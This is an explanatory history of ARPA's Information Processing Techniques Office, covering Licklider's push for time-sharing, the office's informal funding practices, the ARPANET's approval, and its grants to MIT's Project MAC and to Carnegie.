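# ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office and the creation of academic computer science

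## What was ARPA's computing office, and what did it start from?

The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) was the computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a US Department of Defense agency that pays outside groups to do research. From 1962 to 1986, IPTO gave a few American universities large sums for computing research, usually for several years at a time and with few instructions about how to spend them. That money helped build computer science departments and artificial intelligence laboratories. IPTO also paid for early work on interactive computing and computer graphics, and for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet developed.

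The federal government supported computing before IPTO existed. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), federal money made up roughly three quarters of the computer field's funding before 1960, and the Office of Naval Research had helped pay for machines at MIT and Princeton. But each agency bought what it needed for its own mission, and no one had a general plan for the field.

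### University computing around 1960

In 1960, a university computer was a large shared instrument that did calculations for people in other fields, such as physicists and engineers. Most computing centers used batch processing, in which an operator ran programs one after another from a queue and users had no contact with the machine. This kept an expensive machine busy but wasted users' time. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes how users punched a program onto cards, left the cards at the center and came back hours or days later for a printout. If the program had a mistake, they corrected the cards and joined the queue again.

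Few people at universities specialized in computing. A physicist, Philip Morse, ran MIT's Computation Center. Numerical analysis, the study of how to get reliable approximate answers from long calculations, belonged to mathematics departments. A student could hardly get a degree in computing, since Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon) did not found their computer science departments until 1965. Much of the country's training in programming took place at a defense contractor, the System Development Corporation (SDC) in Santa Monica. According to the National Research Council, SDC had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved on to other employers.

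### An agency looking for work, and a computer without any

On October 4, 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. As Van Atta recounts in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, the Pentagon set up ARPA in 1958 as part of the reaction, which was out of proportion to the satellite's technical merits. ARPA's task, in Van Atta's summary, was to keep the United States ahead in military technology and to prevent surprises from its adversaries. The agency answered directly to the Secretary of Defense, outside the Army, Navy and Air Force. (It became DARPA in 1972, when "Defense" joined the name.)

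For its first two years ARPA was mainly a space agency, with a budget of about half a billion dollars in fiscal 1959. Then most of the space projects went to NASA and the military services, and by fiscal 1961 the budget had fallen to just over $200 million. Its largest remaining job was research on ballistic missile defense. ARPA also worked on detecting nuclear tests, on rocket propellants and on materials. It had about seventy professional staff and no laboratories, and its future was uncertain.

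Jack Ruina, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, became director of ARPA on January 20, 1961, the day of President Kennedy's inauguration, and stayed until the summer of 1963. In a DARPA interview, *Dr. Jack Ruina* (2007), he said officials then reasoned that if nobody could prove an idea for a weapon impossible, the Russians were probably working on it, so the United States should too. Ruina thought some of the resulting projects made no technical sense and ended them. In basic research he gave scientific merit more weight than immediate military use, and he left the heads of his offices largely alone. Missile defense and nuclear test detection took most of his time, and he later admitted that he could not remember the budgets of the smaller programs.

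Computing was one of those smaller programs, and it began with a surplus Air Force computer. In the 1950s the Air Force had built SAGE, a network of radars and computers for directing the defense of North America against Soviet bombers. SAGE cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion and was out of date before its completion in 1963, because the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles. The Air Force had also bought a large backup computer for SAGE, the AN/FSQ-32 or Q-32, and then decided it did not need it. Meanwhile SDC, which had written SAGE's software, was running short of Air Force work. The Pentagon's research chief had some interest in using computers for war games and for command and control, which is how military commanders gather information and issue orders. In June 1961 he told ARPA to put the Q-32 and SDC's idle programmers to work on this. The new program, Command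 and Control Research, had $5.8 million for its first year, part of which paid for shipping the Q-32 to Santa Monica and installing it.

The National Research Council gives more weight to President Kennedy's 1961 call for command-and-control systems that were more flexible, better protected and firmly under civilian authority. Both explanations could be true, and few surviving documents would show how much each mattered. But the program's first year suggests that the surplus came first. ARPA spent the money on a single contract, which required SDC to install the machine and prepare war-game scenarios with military, political and economic data. Kennedy's call probably made the expense easy to defend.

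The sum was only about 2 percent of ARPA's budget, which Ruina had brought back up to around $250 million. But it was far more than ARPA's other minor assignments received, and large enough for a new manager to redirect. No military service regarded research on computers for commanders as its own territory, so nobody was likely to object if he redirected the money.

ARPA also asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, which carried out studies for the Pentagon, what research the program should support. In a cautious report of November 1961, the institute's study group said it thought people overrated what computers could do for commanders. It recommended work on programming, languages for communication between machines and their users, more dependable hardware, and basic processes such as pattern perception, learning and problem solving. The list left a good deal of room for general computer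 science, but it did not mention time-sharing, which the program's first head would make his priority.

### Licklider and "Man-Computer Symbiosis"

Ruina needed someone to run both the command-and-control program and a new program in behavioral science. He chose J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had taught himself to program. Licklider (1915–1990) earned his doctorate at the University of Rochester in 1942, studied hearing and speech at Harvard during the war, and moved to MIT in 1950. There he joined an air defense study that needed "one psychologist and 20 physicists," as he told William Aspray and Arthur Norberg in the *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988). The study led to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where SAGE was developed. At Lincoln, the engineer Wesley Clark urged him to spend a couple of hours a day at an experimental computer called the TX-2.

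The TX-2 had a display screen, and its user worked at it directly. Licklider wanted a machine like it for his own research, and in 1957 he left MIT for Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on the understanding that it would buy a digital computer. The first one it bought was cheap and disappointing. Licklider had a model running on an analog computer, which solved the equations thirty times a second while he turned the knobs and watched the result. The digital machine took two and a half days to run the same model and made errors. BBN then obtained the prototype of the PDP-1, the Digital Equipment Corporation's first computer, and Licklider and his colleagues kept it running day and night.

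In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) drew on this experience and on a record of his own working habits. In the spring and summer of 1957, he had tried to note what he did during the hours he counted as work. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. For example, he spent several hours converting figures from six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. Once the figures were comparable, he saw the answer in seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose his research problems largely by how much clerical labor they would take.

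This is thin evidence, as Licklider admitted. He was both the observer and the only subject, and he kept the log loosely because full records would have left too little time for the work. But the division of labor he drew from it did not depend on the exact percentage. People would set the goals, propose the hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would search, calculate, plot and run simulations, all of which they could already do faster than people.

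Batch processing ruled out such a partnership. Users had to specify the whole problem in advance, but many problems become clear only through trial and error, and some of the most important thinking is finding the right question. Batch processing was also too slow for urgent decisions. Licklider imagined a commander using it to direct a battle. The commander would describe his problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, after the battle had ended, the computer would take five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. He would then receive twenty feet of printed numbers that suggested a tactic worth simulating.

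Licklider distinguished this proposal from artificial intelligence, though he did not oppose the field. He was willing to concede that machines would one day do most thinking better than people. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider saw the years until then as an opportunity for the partnership, with perhaps 5 years to develop it and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

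The obstacle was cost, because a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Time-sharing spreads the cost by switching the computer among many users. The computer works on one user's request for a fraction of a second, moves to the next, and returns so soon that each person seems to have the machine alone. Suppose a user thinks for thirty seconds between commands and each command needs half a second of computing. That user occupies the machine less than 2 percent of the time. Thirty such users occupy it about half the time, and each typically gets a reply in about a second and bears a thirtieth of the cost. The system must also stop one user's program from overwriting another's, and Licklider reported that such protections already existed.

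His larger hope was for a "thinking center," which he expected in ten or fifteen years. It would combine the holdings of a library with a powerful computer, and many people would use it at once from their own terminals. Communication lines would join the centers into a network. Time-sharing would divide the cost of a computer among its users, and it would also let them share the information and programs stored there, which they could not have done with separate, unconnected computers.

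The idea of time-sharing predates this paper, and its origin is hard to assign. In 1988 Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that he had probably first heard of it from a British speaker at a Paris conference around 1960. But an unpublished manuscript he wrote in August 1957 already describes several people using one computer on a time-sharing basis. John McCarthy, then at MIT, wrote an influential memo about time-sharing in 1959 and, in Licklider's view, did more than anyone to get systems built.

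Some people who shared Licklider's aims thought time-sharing was the wrong way to achieve them. Wesley Clark opposed it at MIT in 1960. Drawing on a screen in real time required prompt, frequent responses from the computer, which the early shared systems, with many users on typewriters, could not provide. The economic case for time-sharing was also weakening. Licklider conceded in 1962 that computing was getting cheaper, that one person could sometimes justify a medium-sized machine, and that cost mattered less in critical military systems. His hope that users would share libraries and programs explains his preference for time-sharing better than the price of computers does.

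### From command and control to computing

Licklider arrived at ARPA in October 1962. He told James Pelkey in an interview (transcript, Computer History Museum, 2016) that he went to Washington to promote interactive computing. His official task was command and control, and he argued that research on interactive computing was research on command and control. A commander has to take in information, try out alternatives and decide quickly, and Licklider thought no one could build good tools for that without first learning how people and computers could work together on any problem at all. He later conceded that specialists in command and control had not believed this, and that he was really running a program in interactive computing.

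Licklider's superiors let him do it. Ruina had asked the intelligence agencies how they might use large computers and had thought their examples foolish, so he was open to the idea that the field needed more basic work. He was also busy with missiles and relieved to have someone in charge. Licklider split his responsibilities between a behavioral science office and a computing office, and gave the computing office a name with no military content, the Information Processing Techniques Office. He then looked beyond SDC for the strongest academic computing groups, hoping to sign three or four large contracts and some small ones. Eight of the first nine organizations on his 1963 list had work connected with time-sharing.

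Licklider met little resistance. An official in the Secretary of Defense's office who wanted the money spent differently told a junior colleague to write a letter calling the research worthless. The colleague went to Licklider instead, and Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that the two agreed to forget about it.

The military purpose may have been a pretext. Some ARPA managers complained in these years that scientists used military labels to pay for work that no civilian agency would fund. Licklider made only a modest promise. In 1964 he wrote that researchers in artificial intelligence happened to be working on problems basic to command and control, and he avoided predicting when commanders would benefit. He seems to have believed in this connection, but he could not have shown it in 1962, and nobody with authority over him insisted that he try.

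Licklider's successors kept the broad mandate but changed the emphasis. He picked the second director, Ivan Sutherland, who had written a celebrated drawing program on the TX-2 as a graduate student at MIT. By 1965 the office had $15 million a year, far more than the computing budgets of older funders such as the Office of Naval Research. The third director, Robert Taylor, joined ARPA in 1965 as Sutherland's deputy and became director the next year, although the National Research Council says he came from NASA in 1966. Sources give both 1968 and 1969 for the start of Lawrence Roberts's term; the later date fits Taylor's departure in 1969. The table covers the office's first thirteen years.

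| Director | Term | Main theme |
|---|---|---|
| J. C. R. Licklider | 1962–64, and again 1974–75 | Time-sharing and interactive computing (first term) |
| Ivan Sutherland | 1964–66 | Computer graphics |
| Robert Taylor | 1966–69 | Networking, including the start of the ARPANET project |
| Lawrence Roberts | 1969–73 | Building the ARPANET |

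## How did the office decide whom to fund?

IPTO's director usually picked a research group because he already knew its leader. He did not normally invite competing proposals. Unlike the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic research, he did not ask outside scientists to review each proposal in writing.

The field was small enough that a director who traveled could meet most of the people able to lead a large project. Lawrence Roberts, the office's fourth director, guessed in *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (Charles Babbage Institute, 1989) that MIT had thirty to fifty graduate students active in computing around 1960.

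Other agencies helped Licklider make some of his choices. According to the National Research Council, the Office of Naval Research often gave researchers small contracts first and pointed out the promising researchers to ARPA, which then paid for their work on a larger scale. Licklider also invited officials who funded computing at other agencies to compare notes. One of them was Robert Taylor, then at NASA, who had funded the work in which Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed the computer mouse. Licklider funded Engelbart too, partly because Taylor had.

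### From telephone call to contract

A typical award began with a telephone call, according to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Gilliam (2025) quotes in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*. The director or a program manager called a researcher and asked whether he or she would like to do a project for ARPA. If they agreed on an aim, the researcher sent in a proposal that was "essentially approved before it came through the door."

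Roberts received his first ARPA money in much this way. He had worked alongside Ivan Sutherland at Lincoln Laboratory. After Sutherland went to ARPA, he came back to ask whether Roberts needed funding, and they worked out a computer graphics project. Roberts was running his research group at the time, though nobody had formally appointed him.

Two people then had to approve the award, the head of IPTO and the director of ARPA. In the 1960s the head of IPTO often found the project himself, so he only had to persuade the director. An ARPA order recorded their agreement and released the money. Charles Herzfeld, who directed ARPA from 1965 to 1967, said in an interview for DARPA (2007) that an order had to state what the work was, why it was worth doing and how it would help defense. It also had to name who would do the work and who would supervise it. ARPA occasionally issued an order in a day.

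ARPA generally left contracts to another military office, such as the Office of Naval Research, which negotiated the terms with the university and handled the payments. A professor could therefore hold a Navy contract and discuss the research only with ARPA. ARPA's offices shared one group of specialists in law, contracts and finance, and IPTO needed almost no administrators of its own.

The National Research Council credits ARPA with making good use of four existing tools of government finance, rather than with inventing new ones:

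- **No-year money** is money from Congress that does not expire. Most agencies must commit their funds before a deadline or lose them, which encourages hasty awards. An agency with no-year money can wait until it finds the right group.
- **Sole-source procurement** means negotiating with one supplier without inviting others to bid. The agency has to argue that nobody else could do the job as well, which was easy when only a few groups in the country worked on a subject.
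- **An unsolicited proposal** is one that an applicant submits without a published request. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (2008), Taylor said that every IPTO project before the ARPANET had started with one. The word was partly a formality, since the director might have asked for the proposal by telephone.
- **Multi-year forward funding** commits this year's money to work in later years. When Roberts arrived, the office had already paid for Project MAC, MIT's large time-sharing project, three years ahead. Graduate students could start a doctorate there and expect the money to last until they finished.

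The office preferred to fund teams. Taylor could not remember a single award for one person's work. He thought individual researchers had plenty of other places to apply, while interactive computing needed groups that could build whole systems. He also believed that universities were poor at supporting such groups because they reward individual work.

### What trust meant in practice

The leader of a group received money for a broad purpose and decided how to divide it. Typical Pentagon research contracts came with detailed specifications and close monitoring, but ARPA mostly did without them. Alexander McKenzie worked on the ARPANET at BBN, the Cambridge firm that had once employed Licklider. In an interview that Gilliam quotes, he recalled that ARPA cared whether the network worked but did not require BBN to file monthly spending reports or show that each purchase was the most cost-effective.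 The engineers chose a Honeywell 516 as the network's small computer because it was good enough, and they did not invite bids, which would have added about three months.

Accountants were still involved, however. In the early 1970s Jon Postel, who worked on the network's technical standards, complained to McKenzie that government accountants were pressing universities to spend less on travel. Postel thought this was foolish because his contract provided a fixed sum, his own salary came out of it, and he had no reason to spend it on trips he did not need.

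Some of this informality may have come from Lincoln Laboratory, where Licklider, Sutherland and Roberts had all worked. An engineer there remembered using a "pocket of money" meant for advanced research to build a large computer memory, without asking the laboratory's steering committee for approval or telling anyone what the money was for.

Arthur Norberg, the office's historian, stresses in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* (1997) that IPTO's programs had specific objectives and were not general support for computing. A group that agreed to build a time-sharing system had wide freedom in how to build it, but less freedom to build something else. How much the office directed research also depended on who ran it. Sutherland thought good research came from the researchers themselves, while Roberts had firm opinions about which problems deserved ARPA's money.

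The office had no formal peer review and judged research through personal contact. Roberts read proposals, spent whole days hearing groups present their ideas, and visited laboratories. He also tried out ideas on researchers he already funded, including the computer designer Wesley Clark. He told the Charles Babbage Institute that these researchers probably did not realize how much reviewing they were doing. Taylor could also check on the time-sharing systems he funded by logging in and using them from terminals in his office.

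This resembled peer review, but the director could ignore the researchers' advice. Many of them wanted Roberts to cancel the ILLIAC IV, an expensive parallel computer designed at the University of Illinois, and spend the money on their own work. Roberts kept it. He argued that members of Congress could easily see the point of the fastest machine in the country, so it brought the office more money than it cost. He may have been right, but scientific reviewers would not have considered that reason.

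Roberts also stopped funding research when he expected too little from it. He wanted large improvements in areas two or three years beyond what companies would fund. He told MIT to stop using ARPA money for research on compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions, because he thought the gain would be no more than about 10 percent. The researchers were upset, and the university's managers objected that professors should choose their own subjects. Roberts replied that MIT could pay for the research if it thought it worthwhile. He also stopped funding new operating systems because he expected too little improvement.

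Most projects ended less abruptly. Roberts recalled that a project usually closed after its leader had left or its results had dwindled. The office wound down its project at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, after the main people left, and began funding a new institute, ISI. The office based its funding on people more than on institutions or written plans, and money could follow a researcher between universities. The Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989) records that ARPA recruited Feigenbaum in 1964 for a time-sharing project at Berkeley, and that he continued ARPA-sponsored research in artificial intelligence after moving to Stanford the next year.

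### A tiny staff and a growing budget

Roberts deliberately kept the office small. Two or three people ran it when he joined, and about four when he left in 1973. He had noticed that a research manager in one of the military services might control $200,000 a year and hand it out in pieces of about $10,000. That paid for roughly three full-time researchers, so the job attracted someone suited to managing three people. Roberts wanted people who could run a large industrial laboratory, and he thought he could get them only by giving each one around $10 million to spend.

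Having a small staff also led the office to favor large awards. One person awarding $10 million in $10,000 grants would have had a thousand projects to follow. Funding a researcher at a little-known university who wanted a modest sum would have taken nearly as much of the staff's attention as funding a laboratory that wanted a hundred times more.

No single source gives a reliable budget for each year. The figures below mix official records with Roberts's recollections in 1989.

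| Year | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First year, from June 1961 | $5.8 million | Command and Control Research, before Licklider's arrival |
| 1965 | $15 million | National Research Council |
| About 1966–67 | $16 million | Roberts's memory of the budget when he arrived |
| 1967 | $18 million | Congressional records |
| Late 1960s | $30 million, then $45 million | Roberts's memory of the office's spending |
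| 1971 | About $28 million | Congressional records |
| 1973 | About $50 million | Roberts's memory of the budget when he left |

Forward funding may explain part of the disagreement. If Congress provides $15 million in a year when existing projects already have their money, the office can spend it all on new projects while the old ones continue. About $30 million worth of research is then under way. Roberts said he did this, then told Congress that he was running a $30 million program and needed $30 million to continue it.

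The gap in 1971 is harder to explain. Roberts suspected that the congressional list left out a category of money, and he admitted moving projects between categories according to what Congress would accept. Computing's budget grew rapidly even by the lower figure. ARPA's total budget stayed near $250 million, so computing's share rose from about 6 percent in 1965 to between 11 and 20 percent in the early 1970s.

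Roberts found that Congress rarely approved a new program in his field but seldom refused to continue an existing one. So he started new work with money that Congress had approved for something related. For example, he used artificial intelligence funds to begin research on getting computers to understand speech. Once several projects were running, he presented them to Congress as a program and asked for more money.

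### Twenty minutes, a million dollars

The best-known example of ARPA's speed is the approval of the ARPANET. By early 1966 several of IPTO's groups had working time-sharing systems, but they were isolated from each other. Taylor had a separate terminal in his office for each system he used, and had to change seats to switch between them. He had also noticed that people who shared a system became a community, because they discovered each other's programs and interests. He wanted to connect the systems so that these communities could join.

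In February 1966 Taylor took the idea for a network to Herzfeld. Taylor said the project would force researchers to work out how different kinds of computer could communicate, and would let experts on opposite coasts work together. The network might also keep working after some of its parts had failed, which would interest the Defense Department. Herzfeld agreed and took the money from another ARPA project.

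In an interview James Pelkey recorded in 1988, Taylor said the conversation probably lasted 15 minutes (Computer History Museum, *Interview of Robert William "Bob" Taylor*, 2010). He did not remember the sum, but when Pelkey asked whether it was less than a million dollars, he said it was probably about that. The popular story is more definite, saying that the conversation took twenty minutes and Taylor left with a million dollars. By 2008 Taylor was also giving the million-dollar figure without qualification.

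Herzfeld confirmed the million dollars and doubted that the meeting lasted even twenty minutes, but he objected to the suggestion that he had decided on the spot. In *Charles Herzfeld*, an undated interview, he said Taylor "cuts the story short." Herzfeld had overseen IPTO as ARPA's deputy director. Sutherland had sent him to see its work at RAND and MIT and introduced him to the main researchers. He and Taylor had discussed a network many times and had already agreed on the principles.

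The money also moved more slowly than the story implies. Taylor told Pelkey that ARPA did not issue the formal order until after Roberts had come to manage the project, around Christmas 1966. *Charles Herzfeld (1925–2017)*, an online profile, says Herzfeld signed the first check for a study of the network in 1967. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Robert Taylor is one of the most important figures* (2017) says Taylor secured the million by the end of 1966. These dates are compatible if Herzfeld promised the money in February and the paperwork followed about a year later. The short meeting is believable, but it was short because Herzfeld had already spent several years learning about the subject.

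The quick decision also took money from other projects. Herzfeld said an ARPA director always had enough money for something exciting because he could cancel something less exciting. He asked the heads of his offices to rank their projects and stopped funding those at the bottom.

### The same request at the National Science Foundation

Nobody took the network proposal to NSF, so any comparison is partly guesswork. At ARPA, the official who wanted the network could start it himself, whereas at NSF a researcher would have had to write a proposal and get a committee to approve it. The natural reviewers were the people who ran the country's major computers, and Roberts believed that most of those he funded would have voted against joining then.

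NSF was also poorly suited to a project of this kind. The National Research Council says its peer review worked well for individual projects but was unlikely to support large teams. NSF had to consider how it spread its money across the country, while IPTO could keep funding the same few places. In 1967 NSF's new computing office spent $11.3 million of its $12.8 million budget on computing services for universities, so a million dollars for a network would have taken two-thirds of the remainder.

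NSF could fund networks too. In 1968 it spent $5.3 million on links between computers in the same region, mainly so that smaller universities could use larger machines. That service was useful and clearly in demand, whereas the ARPANET was an experiment that many of its future users did not yet want. For such an experiment, relying on one informed official's judgment had an advantage over taking a vote, but it would have let an official impose a bad idea just as easily.

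### Short terms and chosen successors

Short terms were one protection. The National Research Council describes program managers as academics on two-year tours, while Roberts preferred three to five years. He tried to hire people into positions outside the regular civil service so that they could not stay indefinitely and grow stale. Taylor favored short terms because he thought the job gave one person too much influence and control over too much money. He left in 1969, once he was sure the network would work.

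The directors largely chose their own successors, which kept the office's aims steady. When Licklider first met Taylor, he began by discussing Taylor's master's thesis on how people locate sounds. Licklider and Sutherland later recruited Taylor as Sutherland's deputy, although Sutherland did not know him. Taylor ran much of the office while Sutherland was busy with a research group at the National Security Agency.

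After Herzfeld approved the network, Taylor asked Roberts to manage it, but Roberts refused for months because he wanted to stay in research. Then Taylor remembered that ARPA provided about 51 percent of Lincoln Laboratory's funding. He asked Herzfeld to call the laboratory's director, and Herzfeld suggested to the director that it would be in everyone's interest for Roberts to go to Washington. Roberts accepted a few weeks later. In 1989 he confirmed the call but said he had already begun to worry that his research was not reaching anyone outside the laboratory. By his account, everyone understood from his first day that he would take over the office.

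### Was this patronage among friends?

Researchers at departments without large IPTO grants complained that the office had unfairly overlooked them. They had reason to suspect favoritism, since Roberts himself called the process "very introverted" and said the office generally went to a place like MIT and asked what new things people there wanted to do.

Taylor suggested that David Evans, who was going to the University of Utah to lead a new computer science department, build a center of excellence in graphics there with ARPA's support. Evans later recruited Sutherland, Taylor's predecessor, and created a job at Utah for Taylor when he left ARPA. There is no evidence that anyone arranged this in advance, and all three were well qualified. But a modern ethics office would probably object to an official taking a job with a group he had funded.

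Even in an open competition, the director could make his own choice. For the ARPANET, the office published its requirements and invited bids. Taylor told the Computer History Museum in 2008 that his evaluators had ranked BBN second, behind a large electronics company, and that he overruled them. Twenty years earlier, he had said the choice was not close. Both times, he said he chose BBN because its staff came from the same research culture as IPTO's university groups and would work well with them. This was a reasonable concern, since the winner would have to install equipment in those groups' computer rooms. But a closed group can use the same reason to exclude outsiders, and a company from outside that culture could have done little to meet the requirement.

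Defenders of the system answer that the alternatives were worse. Frank Heart, who led BBN's work on the ARPANET, argued that the government usually let people who did not understand a technology write long lists of requirements, then hired the lowest bidder, who often understood it least. He pointed out that the first ARPANET equipment was running on site nine months after BBN won the contract, which is a matter of record. McKenzie thought the old ARPA held people accountable for their results rather than for every penny. Both men worked for BBN, which benefited from the arrangement, so their testimony is not neutral.

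The office did not fund only people it knew. Roberts funded work on radio networks at the University of Hawaii, where nobody in the office had known anyone. He also cut work at MIT, which a simple system of favors would have protected. Still, these examples come from the officials who made the decisions. Finding out how much good research the office missed would require following the people it turned down, and those it never telephoned left no proposals to examine.

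## What did the money build at MIT and Carnegie?

Licklider gave MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology broad ARPA contracts. MIT used its contract for Project MAC, a large research laboratory that built time-sharing systems and paid for research in artificial intelligence. The teaching of computing stayed in MIT's electrical engineering department. Carnegie used its contract to support almost everyone who worked on computing there, and in 1965 that group became an ARPA-supported computer science department.

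### MIT before Project MAC

MIT had already run one expensive computer project for the military. Whirlwind, its first digital computer, began in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator. According to the National Research Council, the engineer in charge, Jay Forrester, planned a two-year program costing $875,000, but by 1947 he expected the computer alone to cost almost $3 million. By 1949 Whirlwind was using nearly 65 percent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget. The office planned to cut the project's funding from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951, but Whirlwind survived and became the basis for SAGE.

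A decade later, MIT could not agree on a computer for its own researchers. John McCarthy recalled in *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989) that the university set up a committee around 1960 to study its future computing needs. Three full professors made up its upper level, but two of them were not on speaking terms, and McCarthy thought the three might never have met. The lower level did the work. Herbert Teager, an assistant professor, led it until the other members rebelled and McCarthy took over. Only Teager supported the committee's "majority report", while everyone else supported the minority report.

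Teager wanted MIT to get a Stretch, IBM's most powerful computer. McCarthy and the others wanted to invite manufacturers to propose a machine suited to time-sharing. IBM then asked MIT's president to hold off, saying it might be able to meet the university's needs at little or no cost, but did nothing. When McCarthy was told to do a new study of the demand for time-sharing, he thought it was like asking ditchdiggers whether they wanted steam shovels. He left for Stanford in the fall of 1962. He later thought MIT would have done better to follow Teager's advice.

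Meanwhile Fernando Corbató, who worked at MIT's Computation Center, had built an interim system that became the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS). He demonstrated it before Licklider arrived at ARPA. But it ran on the center's own computer, which was not available for time-sharing full time, and McCarthy saw no prospect of the center dedicating the machine to it.

### Licklider, Fano and the 1963 contract

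Licklider wanted McCarthy to lead a time-sharing project at MIT and was disappointed when McCarthy left. Robert Fano, a professor of electrical engineering, led it instead. McCarthy said Fano had not previously worked on time-sharing or even computing, and Aspray replied that Fano admitted this. The project began in 1963 as Project MAC, which stood for both "multiple-access computer" and "machine-aided cognition."

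People disagreed about whose idea the project was. McCarthy had heard that Licklider practically forced it on MIT, but at the project's 25th-anniversary reunion he heard Fano describe a more equal arrangement. McCarthy's version was secondhand, since he had already left MIT. Fano was there but had reason to present MIT as a willing partner. The earlier delays suggest that MIT's administration would not have paid for such a project on its own. But Licklider did not have to persuade MIT's researchers that time-sharing was worth trying, since Corbató had already built a time-sharing system.

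ARPA's most important contribution was a separate computer, which let the project offer time-sharing as a regular service without taking computing time from the rest of the university. CTSS started with 24 terminals and later had 160. An earlier experiment at BBN had shown that the number of users mattered. McCarthy had supervised the building of a small time-sharing system there, but the company did not use it once it was finished, because BBN had few enough people that they could sign up for the whole machine in turn.

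Project MAC then began a more ambitious system, Multics, with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. General Electric supplied the computer, and Bell Laboratories helped write the software until it withdrew in 1969.

### Artificial intelligence at Project MAC

For several years, Project MAC's block grant also paid for the artificial intelligence group around Marvin Minsky, who had started work on the subject at MIT with McCarthy. The group did not share the project's enthusiasm for time-sharing. Its members were used to reserving a computer and having it to themselves. When they got a PDP-6, a large machine from the Digital Equipment Corporation, some of them threatened to destroy it if anyone made it a time-sharing machine. Eventually they wrote their own time-sharing system, called the Incompatible Timesharing System as a joke about CTSS.

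The MIT group had its own culture of openness. Allen Newell of Carnegie told Norberg (1991), in *An Interview with Allen Newell*, that MIT's machine had no passwords for five or six years, so anyone who could connect to it could reach the core of the operating system. Researchers around the country found one of Minsky's papers on the machine and copied it without his knowledge, and Minsky was proud that they had. The openness lasted until ARPA insisted on passwords.

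In 1970 the artificial intelligence group split from Project MAC to become a separate laboratory, and the rest of the project later became the Laboratory for Computer Science. McCarthy thought the two groups had never got along well. He described the artificial intelligence group as full of hackers, and said the executives who ran Project MAC were sometimes only slightly connected with the science. He probably sympathized with the hackers, since he ran a similar laboratory at Stanford.

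IPTO did not pay for all of this research. Norberg found that some of the early money for artificial intelligence at MIT, around the time the group was separating from Project MAC, came from an "automata" program in another Pentagon office. That program aimed to find ways to use sensing in military systems.

Project MAC, one of the world's largest computing research projects, could buy computers and pay researchers and students, but it could not grant degrees. Students took their degrees in existing departments such as electrical engineering. In 1975, more than a decade after Project MAC began, that department added "computer science" to its name and became the first at MIT with computing in its title.

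### A letter and $300,000

Computing came to Carnegie through the business school. In the late 1950s the university's computer, an IBM 650, stood in the school's basement. Alan Perlis, who worked on programming languages, ran it as a computation center for the whole university. Herbert Simon, a professor at the school, studied how organizations make decisions. Newell had come from the RAND Corporation to work with him, and the two used computers to study human thinking. With Cliff Shaw of RAND, they had written the Logic Theorist, one of the first working artificial intelligence programs, which proved theorems in mathematical logic.

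Newell said that IPTO offered him and Simon money without their asking for it. In 1962 Licklider wrote to Bert Green, the new head of Carnegie's psychology department, whom he knew well from Lincoln Laboratory. Licklider had $300,000 to spend and asked Green for a letter, which served as the proposal for "research in information processing."

Newell was describing events he took no part in, and some of the details are doubtful. He said Licklider had to spend the money within six weeks because the year was ending, but ARPA's money did not expire. The size of the award is also unclear. Norberg thought the $300,000 was the first part of an award of more than $1 million, and Newell believed the award ran for five years.

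Perlis and Newell became the principal investigators and used the money to support Systems and Communication Sciences, a program that they, Simon, Green and others had set up across several departments. The program had no other money of its own. Its fifteen or so graduate students worked together in the computation center. Newell could not remember what they had bought with the first award. He supposed that it had paid salaries and supported students, and he was sure that nobody had started a new project because of it.

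Licklider asked for a proposal the next time, and in 1964 Newell wrote a longer one arguing that Carnegie should become a center of excellence. Around then, Carnegie received what Newell called the best funding arrangement he had ever heard of. The contract covered the next three years, and each year ARPA added another. In 1966, for example, Carnegie would already have its money for 1967 and 1968 and would be discussing only 1969. The proposals could be short, since no one can say in much detail what research they will be doing three years later.

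### One pot of money

The computer scientists worked in the computation center, which they shared with people from all over the university. Working out which supplies, down to the pencils, were for ARPA's research would have been tedious, so ARPA agreed to pay 55 percent of the center's budget and Carnegie the other 45 percent, with no questions asked. This saved a lot of accounting, but it meant nobody could tell whether ARPA was subsidizing other departments' computing or the university was subsidizing ARPA's research.

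ARPA's money also paid part of the salary of everyone on the computer science faculty, including theorists and a linguist whose research had little to do with Newell's. A new professor did not have to win a grant before starting work. The same fund paid all the graduate students. In many science departments, a student's stipend comes from one professor's grant, so the student must work on that professor's project. At Carnegie, students could choose an adviser without asking who had money. Newell's students chose their own topics, and he kept his research with Simon separate.

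Perlis and Newell divided the work of running the contract without formally agreeing to. Perlis dealt with ARPA and with the Air Force officials who administered it, while Newell took charge of the proposals. Perlis headed the mathematics department, the computation center and, later, the computer science department, all at the same time. Newell said Perlis could do this because he did not believe in administration and made decisions quickly. Neither man believed in organizing research into projects.

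ARPA asked for little in return. Newell recalled no technical direction from the office in the 1960s, though he assumed Perlis had talked with officials there about research. He did not remember Licklider ever visiting. When the department had to report on its progress, it published essays on some of its research for general scientific readers. Newell said the department did not want to tell anybody everything it was doing.

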